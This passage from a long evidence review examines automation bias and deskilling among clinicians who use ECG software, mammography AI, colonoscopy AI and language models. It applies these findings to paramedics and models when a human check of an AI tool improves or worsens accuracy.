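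These experiments all scored clinicians' readings, which may miss part of the harm. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case and an ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation, and asked them to read the tracing and choose a treatment. The wrong interpretation had no measurable effect on how they read the ECG, but 30% of the residents who saw it recommended a procedure to reopen the arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who read the tracing as showing heart muscle short of blood, 54% recommended the procedure with the wrong interpretation and 25% without it.

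The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may be peculiar to that case. The same pattern could plausibly occur in an ambulance, though. A paramedic who privately doubts a tracing may still call out the heart attack team because the machine printed "STEMI" on a strip that the hospital will also see. A test that asked only "Is this a STEMI?" would record a correct answer from that paramedic and miss the mistaken call-out.

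### Errors that doctors left uncorrected

Lindow and colleagues looked for the same problem in Swedish primary care. They searched six months of ECGs from 31 health centres for every patient whose printout mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, rhythm disorders in which the upper chambers of the heart beat too fast to pump properly. Both can cause strokes, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which make the blood less likely to clot. Specialists reread the 988 tracings and found that the software was wrong about 89 (9%). It was wrong in 34% of its flutter diagnoses but only 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses. Extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm look irregular, caused about half of the errors.

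The researchers could find the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients. Doctors had corrected the machine's error in 41 cases and accepted it in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed on record, but this is little reassurance because, at the bleeding rates Lindow and colleagues cite, a group of 12 would have about an even chance of having no major bleeds for a year or two.

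These figures don't show how many of the 36 doctors the printout misled. Some of the rhythms were difficult, and a doctor who saw only the tracing might also have diagnosed fibrillation. Checking by doctors roughly halved the number of false diagnoses. But the researchers followed up only the patients with wrong printouts, so they could not count how often doctors rejected a correct one. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who got the rhythm right every time.

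Hospital doctors have done better. In a study by Bogun and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues cite, the ordering doctor left 24% of such errors uncorrected. About 10% of all patients with a wrong printout received different treatment because of it. Doctors corrected 85% of the errors in a later hospital study by Bae and colleagues. Primary care doctors read fewer ECGs and cover a much wider range of illness, so they are probably the better comparison for paramedics.

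*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that, in a large American dataset, the share of ECG printouts that doctors altered fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. The software improved over that period, which may explain the fall, but doctors trusting it more and checking it less would produce the same trend. The researchers counted any difference in wording as a change and had no independent reading of the tracings, so they could not tell which explanation was right or how often doctors should have changed the printout.

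The share of reports that doctors altered varied unevenly with experience. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience altered 25%, those with 16 to 23 years 42%, and those with more than 36 years 28%. The least experienced accepted the most reports unchanged, as expected if less expert readers defer more, but the most senior doctors accepted almost as many. The groups may also have read reports on different patients.

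Doctors removed diagnoses much more often than they added them. They deleted 7,290 mentions of heart attack and related problems and added 869. They deleted "anterior infarct", the words on the printout of the 29-year-old woman who died, from 45% of the reports that contained it. Her monitor ran different software, and many of these statements concern old heart attacks, so the figure doesn't justify ignoring the warning. Doctors may have deleted more than they added because the software reports heart attacks too often, or because they find it easier to delete a wrong statement than to notice a missing one.

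### Wrong and missing prompts in breast screening

The largest effects come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI tool would suggest a BI-RADS score, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks, for each of 50 mammograms. In fact, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

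| Radiologists | Correct scores, suggestion right | Correct scores, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group gave the correct score less than half the time. The radiologists could see a suggestion in both columns. Nobody measured how they would have scored the same images without one, so the fall of 60 points overstates how much a wrong suggestion reduces accuracy compared with unaided reading. BI-RADS categories also have no sharp boundaries, so a reader can easily move one step towards a suggestion. That is harder with a STEMI criterion measured in millimetres, at least when the ST elevation is clear.

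In a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because there were few readers and the researchers chose an unusually high share of cases with AI errors.

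This is an error of omission, the kind that ambulance incident reports are least likely to reveal. If the absence of a prompt can make a screening specialist overlook a cancer, a printed "normal ECG" might make a paramedic overlook a borderline ST segment. Nobody has measured this effect in paramedics separately from the effect of false alarms.

People may be no more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine than from another person. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI system or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A wrong second opinion over the telephone could therefore mislead a crew about as much as a wrong printout does.

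### Doctors who had been taught about AI errors

One obvious remedy is to teach people that the tool can be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate an AI tool's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. Half of the doctors received the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

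Blinded reviewers scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases in the altered group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The unaltered group also named the right diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

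The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, even when they are free to ignore the advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial didn't test whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also used written cases, which differ a great deal from ECGs. A language model gives a fluent argument for its diagnosis, and checking that argument takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis, whereas a clinician can check a printed ST measurement with a ruler.

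### Would paramedics be misled as often?

The machine was wrong far more often in these experiments than it is in service. Half of the messages were wrong in the tests by Pilbery and Novotny, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment. In contrast, the Los Angeles software was wrong about STEMI in 1.4% of recordings. Monitors make many more mistakes about other things. Kraik and colleagues found at least one error in about 39% of one machine's full printouts. So a paramedic may be used to seeing wrong statements about rhythm but almost never see a wrong one about a heart attack.

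Frequent errors probably make people more alert. Someone who has caught two machine errors in ten tracings will check the eleventh more carefully, as the volunteers did when the reliability of their gauge monitor kept changing. Errors are rare in everyday use, and people miss a larger share of rare things. If so, the experiments underestimate how often a busy paramedic would miss an error.

Other features of the experiments suggest that real crews would follow a wrong machine less often than the participants did. The paramedics in Pilbery's test had nothing at stake and, unlike a real crew, could not examine the patient or record the ECG again. Many English crews also already distrust the software, whereas Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust before introducing errors.

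These differences may not affect both kinds of error equally. A false alarm gives the crew a finding to check, but when the machine misses a STEMI, nothing on the printout prompts them to look again. The experiments may therefore overstate how often paramedics would act on false alarms and understate how often they would accept a false "normal".

As a rough estimate, a paramedic who records 250 ECGs a year would see about 3.5 wrong software statements about STEMI at the Los Angeles rates. If each one lowers the chance of a correct reading by six percentage points, as in the test with paramedics, the software would cause the paramedic to misread an ECG about once every five years. If the loss is 32 points, as for the cancers missed in breast screening, this would happen about once a year. Any paramedic would find it hard to notice an effect that occurs once every five years, but at that rate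 a service with 1,000 paramedics would still have about 200 such misreadings a year, most of them false alarms.

Inexperienced paramedics probably follow wrong output at a rate closer to the higher figure. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, and the Czech trainees outside cardiology seemed more susceptible than the cardiology trainees. A paramedic who has seen few lateral STEMIs has little experience to help them notice when a printout misses one.

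### Can the display reduce the effect?

Designers have tried to help users by adding explanations to AI output. Sánchez points out that most explanations of a neural network are approximations that a second program calculates afterwards. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Digital Health Insights describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care doctors and members of the public judged pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of AI support. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did more harm than good in some situations, and confident-sounding AI answers easily swayed the public. On an ECG, printed ST measurements are easier to check than a heat map.

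A confidence display would show users when to be careful. *SPICED-ACS*, by Knoery, Bond and colleagues, tested one in 2019 on 91 clinicians, of whom ambulance staff were the largest group. In an online survey, each participant judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. Most of the ECGs came with a percentage presented as the computer's certainty of a STEMI, but the researchers had generated these percentages at random.

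Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with the certainty figure (74%) and, by subtraction from the paper's counts, in 574 of 727 without it (79%). This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the figure improved accuracy slightly. The published odds ratios imply the following breakdown.

| Certainty of a STEMI shown | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 75% |
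| High (80–100%) | 65% |

Only the high-certainty figures gave a result clearly different from showing no figure. Since two-thirds of the tracings did not show a STEMI, a high percentage was usually misleading, and people who followed it would have made more mistakes. But the number of readings in each group suggests that every participant saw the same figure on a given tracing, with about nine tracings per certainty level, so the tracings with high figures may have been harder. Knoery and colleagues also found no clear difference between correct and incorrect figures, which is odd if people were following the percentages. The experiment can't show whether an accurate confidence display would help ambulance crews.

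A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a display that carried real information. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and score for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

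The doctors may have done better because the light showed them where to look, rather than because they had become more sceptical in general, but that would still be useful. In an ambulance, a second ECG program could play the same role by checking the first and flagging disagreement, although both might miss the same borderline tracings.

Novotny and colleagues tried offering trainees several diagnoses instead of one. With four suggestions, the trainees' odds of a correct answer were 4.4 times as high as with a single wrong suggestion. This overstates the benefit, because the trainees were reading the same tracings for the third time and the list always included the right answer, which a real monitor's list might not.

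### Reading the tracing first

Paramedics could avoid anchoring on the printout if they committed to their own reading before seeing it. Sánchez recommends this order but notes that nobody has tested whether teaching it improves doctors' diagnoses. Two experiments outside emergency care give some idea of what to expect.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and the others saw them only after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made 199 online volunteers think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that required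 them to answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but the volunteers liked them less.

Reading the ECG first therefore seems to weaken the machine's influence whether it is right or wrong, and so to reduce the benefit of its correct warnings. A crew that has written "normal" may stick to that answer even when the printout correctly reports a STEMI. Reading first helps only if the crew treats a disagreement as a reason to repeat the ECG or seek advice.

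It would also take time on a call where the crew has ten minutes to both record and read the ECG. Entering a one-word answer on the monitor, such as "STEMI", "not STEMI" or "unsure", would take a few seconds, and the monitor could hide its interpretation until the paramedic had answered. For an urgent alarm, the monitor would need to show its interpretation after a short time even without an answer, so that a correct "STEMI" did not stay hidden while the crew was busy with a collapsing patient.

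Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians overrule an AI tool, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either blind acceptance or an accurate tool. Present data cannot distinguish between the two, but a record of what each paramedic thought before the printout appeared would. The ambulance service could count how often paramedics changed their minds after seeing the printout, and use hospital diagnoses to check whether the changes were for the better.

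## Does using AI wear down the clinician's own skill?

Following a wrong printout spoils a single reading, but years of working with the answer printed beside the tracing may also make a paramedic worse at reading tracings without it. Nobody seems to have tested for this in paramedics. The best clinical evidence comes from two colonoscopy studies, which had different results. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths without AI once they had started using it, whereas doctors in Norway did about as well after a period with AI as before it.

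### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Clinics therefore judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. The AI tools in both studies analyse the video during the examination and mark suspected polyps on the screen.

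Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at the records of four Polish clinics that installed such a tool in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the tool on some days and not on others, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI was 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

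*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies.

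| Examinations with a finding (total examinations) | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors, any adenoma | 28.4% (795) | 25.3% (734) | 22.4% (648) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% (1,075) | 26.7% (1,088) | 27.2% (1,045) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% (678) | 39.5% (651) | 36.3% (476) |

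In Norway, neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The odds ratio was 0.93 for the experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34).

### What else could explain the Polish fall?

The fall in Poland is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but other things changed when the AI arrived. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the clinics to take more patients with symptoms from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. But the study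 left out screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study.

The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and this barely changed the result (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any change in the doctors.

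The examinations with AI don't show whether the doctors got worse. An earlier randomised trial had found that this tool raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so a rate of 25.3% with AI would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the doctors achieved. One would expect these figures if the doctors had got worse and the tool made up part of the loss, but also if the doctors had stayed the same and the later patients had fewer adenomas.

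Doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly six per 100 examinations. This might mean the patients were similar and the doctors missed only minor growths, but advanced adenomas were so rare that a fall of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed.

Detection rates fell most, by 8 and 12 percentage points, at the clinics where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who hurry find less, so these times could have shown whether their behaviour had changed.

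Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' behaviour changed. They told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". An eye-tracking experiment they cite gives some support, since endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker might also search less widely when the AI is off.

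This would be a change of habit, which could happen within weeks. Osmani doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose the ability itself in three months, and that seems right. A service might correct a habit with a reminder or a few days without the tool, but someone who has forgotten what to look for has to relearn it.

### How much does the Norwegian study rule out?

The Norwegian study rules out a large and lasting loss among the experienced doctors, at least on its own measure, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. Its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. The interval also overlaps with the Polish study's, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two odds ratios about one time in 14. The two studies may therefore contradict each other less than their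 conclusions suggest.

The two studies also measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. Most of the Norwegian doctors did about 100 or more examinations in the last phase, so the average could have hidden a dip in the first 20. The Norwegian study had no examinations without AI during the middle phase, when an effect like the one in the Polish study would have appeared.

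The two studies may also have reached different results because they measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, confirmed under a microscope, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or more. Doctors who had become careless about very small growths would look worse in the Polish figures but unchanged in the Norwegian ones. Doctors also estimate size differently, which adds noise to the Norwegian figures.

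The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool or made little use of its prompts. If so, those doctors handed little of the task to the AI, and their own skill was unlikely to suffer.

The results for the inexperienced doctors are weaker still. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Their combined detection rate fell from 24.7% in the first phase to 17.9% in the last, but with only 56 examinations, that could easily be chance. The other four doctors' rate rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. The group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% therefore came mostly from doctors with low detection rates doing fewer examinations in the last phase.

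In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors also saw older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found polyps less often. Both changes should have raised the detection rate. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for differences between doctors but apparently not for these differences between patients, so it may hide a small decline. By then, these doctors were also about a year and a half further into the study and should have improved with practice. A flat result could mean that AI did them no harm, or that it cancelled some of what they would otherwise have learned.

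A third study, from Japan, is more reassuring about long-term use. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists who did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve in the examinations without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved faster without it.

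*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, raises a different worry, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the study, doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. But the researchers matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so more of the patients with cancer may have happened to be examined without AI.

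Sánchez classes the evidence for lasting loss of skill in medicine as a "signal", a grade for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to confounding. That seems fair, since Budzyń and colleagues later called their own work "hypothesis-generating". All three studies most plausibly suggest that AI can make some experienced doctors search less carefully while it is part of their routine, and that nobody has yet found a lasting loss of ability.

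### A quick loss of effort

Experiments outside medicine can separate the effect of AI from changes in patients or workload, because researchers decide at random who gets the tool. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. Some participants could ask the language model GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the model without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

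In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% of those who had worked alone throughout. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The analysis kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of those who worked alone.

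The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions (8% against 1%). In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

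How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the tool. The two kinds of user had scored similarly at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation.

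The AI users had missed out on about a dozen practice problems, and some had apparently stopped trying. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, whereas a paramedic with a sick patient has much better reasons to make an effort. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect could have disappeared by the next day. Still, the experiments make it more plausible that the Polish doctors' performance could fall within three months, because they show that people can quickly start to rely on a tool.

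### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so they are a better guide to long-term effects. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. Most still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, even though they rarely practised without automation.

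The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. Navigating without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. A paramedic faces a similar situation when the software is wrong. All 16 pilots noticed something odd when their altimeter began to lag. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they had strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better, possibly because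 that training covers only a few familiar faults.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep the skill by closely following what the automation does, and lose it when their minds drift. If that is right, a paramedic who works through each tracing alongside the software may keep more skill than one who reads only the printed statement. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. It also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

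*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a larger test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This suggests that hand skills fade too, at least when the test requires precision. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and also use automation heavily, so the result could reflect lack of practice as much as the automation.

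Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high level of skill but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a group of accountants lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI in the modern sense, but most ECG programs on ambulance monitors don't either, so the comparison is fairly close.

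### Trainees who never learn to work without it

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots learned their skills before they came to depend on a machine. A student who has the machine from the first day may never acquire the skill, which Yuhe Ke and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, call "never-skilling". Unlike a deskilled clinician, who can revive old knowledge with a refresher, this student would have to learn the skill from the beginning. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect never-skilling, because the student has no period of working without the machine to use as a baseline.

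The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, described in Scientific American. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. Paramedics also have to find errors when they check an AI tool, so this is the kind of learning an ambulance service most needs to protect. However, the trial covered only one session, and more practice might have closed the gap.

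A similar pattern appeared among school pupils in a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe. Pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutor version with more structured support reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Medical researchers have mostly measured how trainees perform while using AI, as in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Better results with the tool are good for patients, but they don't show that the trainee has learned anything. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors found clearly more polyps with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last, but it disappeared once they removed the tool and adjusted for differences between doctors.

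*UPSKILLING OF OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS PERFORMANCE OVER TIME WITH COMPUTER ASSISTED DIAGNOSIS USE* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) claims that doctors learn from AI, but the doctors it studied may have learned only when to believe the tool, rather than how to recognise polyps better. The study analysed 2,855 polyps that doctors in Montreal had classified by eye before a laboratory examined them. The odds of a correct answer rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could have been chance. If the doctors had become better at recognising polyps, their unassisted accuracy should have improved too, and there is little sign that it did. The study also did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and 12 of the 30 never used it.

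Even so, AI might teach people if they used it the right way. The participants who asked GPT-5 for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had worked alone. A student paramedic who reads a tracing before seeing the software's answer gets immediate feedback on every ECG, whereas hospitals seldom tell crews what they found. The student would also learn the software's mistakes, so a teacher would need to supply the confirmed diagnosis when the student and the software disagreed. A student who always sees the printout first gets much less practice making the decision.

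Letters about the Polish study propose that trainees and qualified doctors work for periods with the AI switched off. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand part of a task to a reliable tool can give more attention to the rest, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. A paramedic who spends less time measuring ST segments could likewise spend more time on the patient. But this argument depends on knowing which abilities to preserve, and a paramedic who has to check the software needs to be able to read the tracing.

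### What might this mean for paramedics?

No study has followed paramedics before and after they began to use an AI tool, so any answer for them must be inferred from other research. Paramedics differ most from endoscopists in how many positive cases they see. Experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about 28 of every 100 examinations. At the Los Angeles rate of 3.7 STEMIs a year, a paramedic would need about seven and a half years to see 28.

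A paramedic who reads only three or four STEMIs a year gets little practice from them, so in one way there is less to lose when software reads them too. Most of what the paramedic knows about STEMI probably comes from training, and much of the decline in skill would happen even without AI.

A paramedic could lose practice on the other 246 or so tracings a year by trusting a printed "normal ECG" and no longer measuring the ST segment. A more accurate tool would probably make the problem worse. Many English crews distrust their present software and say they read the tracing themselves, rather like the experienced Norwegian doctors who gained nothing from AI. They would have much less reason to read it if they had a neural network that was hardly ever wrong.

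A paramedic would also find it harder than the Norwegian doctors would to recover lost skill. The doctors went back to working without AI and soon saw dozens of polyps. A paramedic who switched off the software for three months would see about one STEMI, and might not learn whether they had read it correctly. Ordinary work could restore the habit of looking at the tracing, but the paramedic would need to practise on stored tracings to regain the ability to recognise a subtle heart attack.

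Most paramedics have no skill to lose in the tasks done by stroke headsets or by neural networks that detect a blocked artery without ST elevation. If these tools arrive before anyone teaches the signs, new paramedics will be in the same position as the students who had AI from the start.

Researchers could test for deskilling in ambulance crews by pooling cases from many paramedics. If AI had the same relative effect on crews as in the Polish study, it would cut the share of STEMIs they recognise unaided from 90% to 71%. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 65 STEMIs from before crews started using the tool and 65 from after. Seventy paramedics would see 65 STEMIs in about three months, whereas one paramedic would take 17 years.

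A quicker method would be to compare ambulance services. Some English crews use monitors with automatic interpretation switched off, while others have had it on for years. Researchers could give both groups the same tracings, including a realistic share of normal ones, without the automatic interpretation. The services may also differ in training and recruitment, so a gap between them would not prove that the software caused it. But if crews who had always had the interpretation read the tracings just as well, a large deskilling effect from the present software would look much less likely.

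## Does a human check improve results in emergency care?

A paramedic who reads ECGs well can still make the software's results worse by overruling it when it is right. Emergency trials have mostly tested whether people do better with a tool than without it. Only one of the trials described here also allows a comparison between people using the tool and the tool alone. In that trial, Swedish ambulance dispatchers made better choices with the tool than without it, but they would probably have done slightly better still by following it every time. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with paramedics and ECGs.

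### When a check helps and when it harms

Let s be the tool's sensitivity, c the share of its misses that the person catches, and w the share of its correct alarms that the person wrongly overrules. Then

joint sensitivity = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)c.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool finds 90% of STEMIs, and that the paramedic catches 40% of its misses and overrules 5% of its correct alarms. Joint sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, slightly worse than the tool alone. There are nine correct alarms for every miss, so the paramedic's check loses 4.5% of all STEMIs and recovers only 4%. The check breaks even when the share of correct alarms overruled is c(1 − s)/s, where s is the tool's sensitivity and c is the share of its misses that the paramedic catches. In this example, that is 4.4%.

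Specificity works the same way. If t is the tool's specificity, f the share of its false alarms that the person catches, and v the share of its correct clearances that the person overrules, then

joint specificity = t(1 − v) + (1 − t)f.

If the tool has a specificity of 95%, and the paramedic catches half of its false alarms and overrules 1% of its correct clearances, their combined specificity is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 96.6%. These inputs are also illustrative.

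In 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a STEMI, the tool alone would find 180 and raise 490 false alarms. With a paramedic checking its results, 179 would be found and there would be about 338 false alarms. The check would therefore prevent 152 false alarms but add one missed STEMI, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If the paramedic overruled 15% of correct alarms instead of 5%, the check would add 19 misses instead of one, and would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than eight times as bad as a false alarm.

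A better tool leaves less room for human error. Assume a paramedic catches 40% of the STEMIs the tool misses. The paramedic can then overrule up to 12% of correct alarms without lowering overall sensitivity if the tool finds 77% of STEMIs, but only 0.8% if it finds 98%. A paramedic who improved on the results of a 40-year-old algorithm could therefore do harm when checking a very accurate neural network, even with the same skill at reading ECGs.

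A crew that distrusts the software tends to catch more of its errors (c) but also to reject more of its good advice (w). A crew prone to automation bias tends to do less of both. A crew can raise c without raising w only by getting better at telling errors from good advice.

The online experiment by Pilbery and colleagues gives a rough idea of both shares, although it mixed STEMIs with mimics. Paramedics who could see the software's message gave the wrong answer on 13% of the tracings the software had read correctly and the right answer on 71% of those it had misread. At those rates, their final answers would be more accurate than the software's only if the software were right on less than about 85% of such tracings. Paramedics would presumably reject far fewer correct messages on easier ECGs.

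An ambulance service can also let paramedics add an alarm but not cancel one, much like the rule for ordinary paramedics in Victoria. Then w is zero, and sensitivity can't fall below the tool's own. With the figures above, sensitivity rises to 94%, and eight more STEMIs are found in 10,000 patients. But all the tool's false alarms remain, and the paramedics add 93 of their own.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

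The best-known trial of AI in emergency care took place in a call centre in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, the emergency call-taker has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says, send an ambulance, and explain how to do chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a neural network that listened to these calls. Every second, it updated the probability that the caller was describing an arrest. If the probability passed a threshold, it could display a prominent alert on the call-taker's screen.

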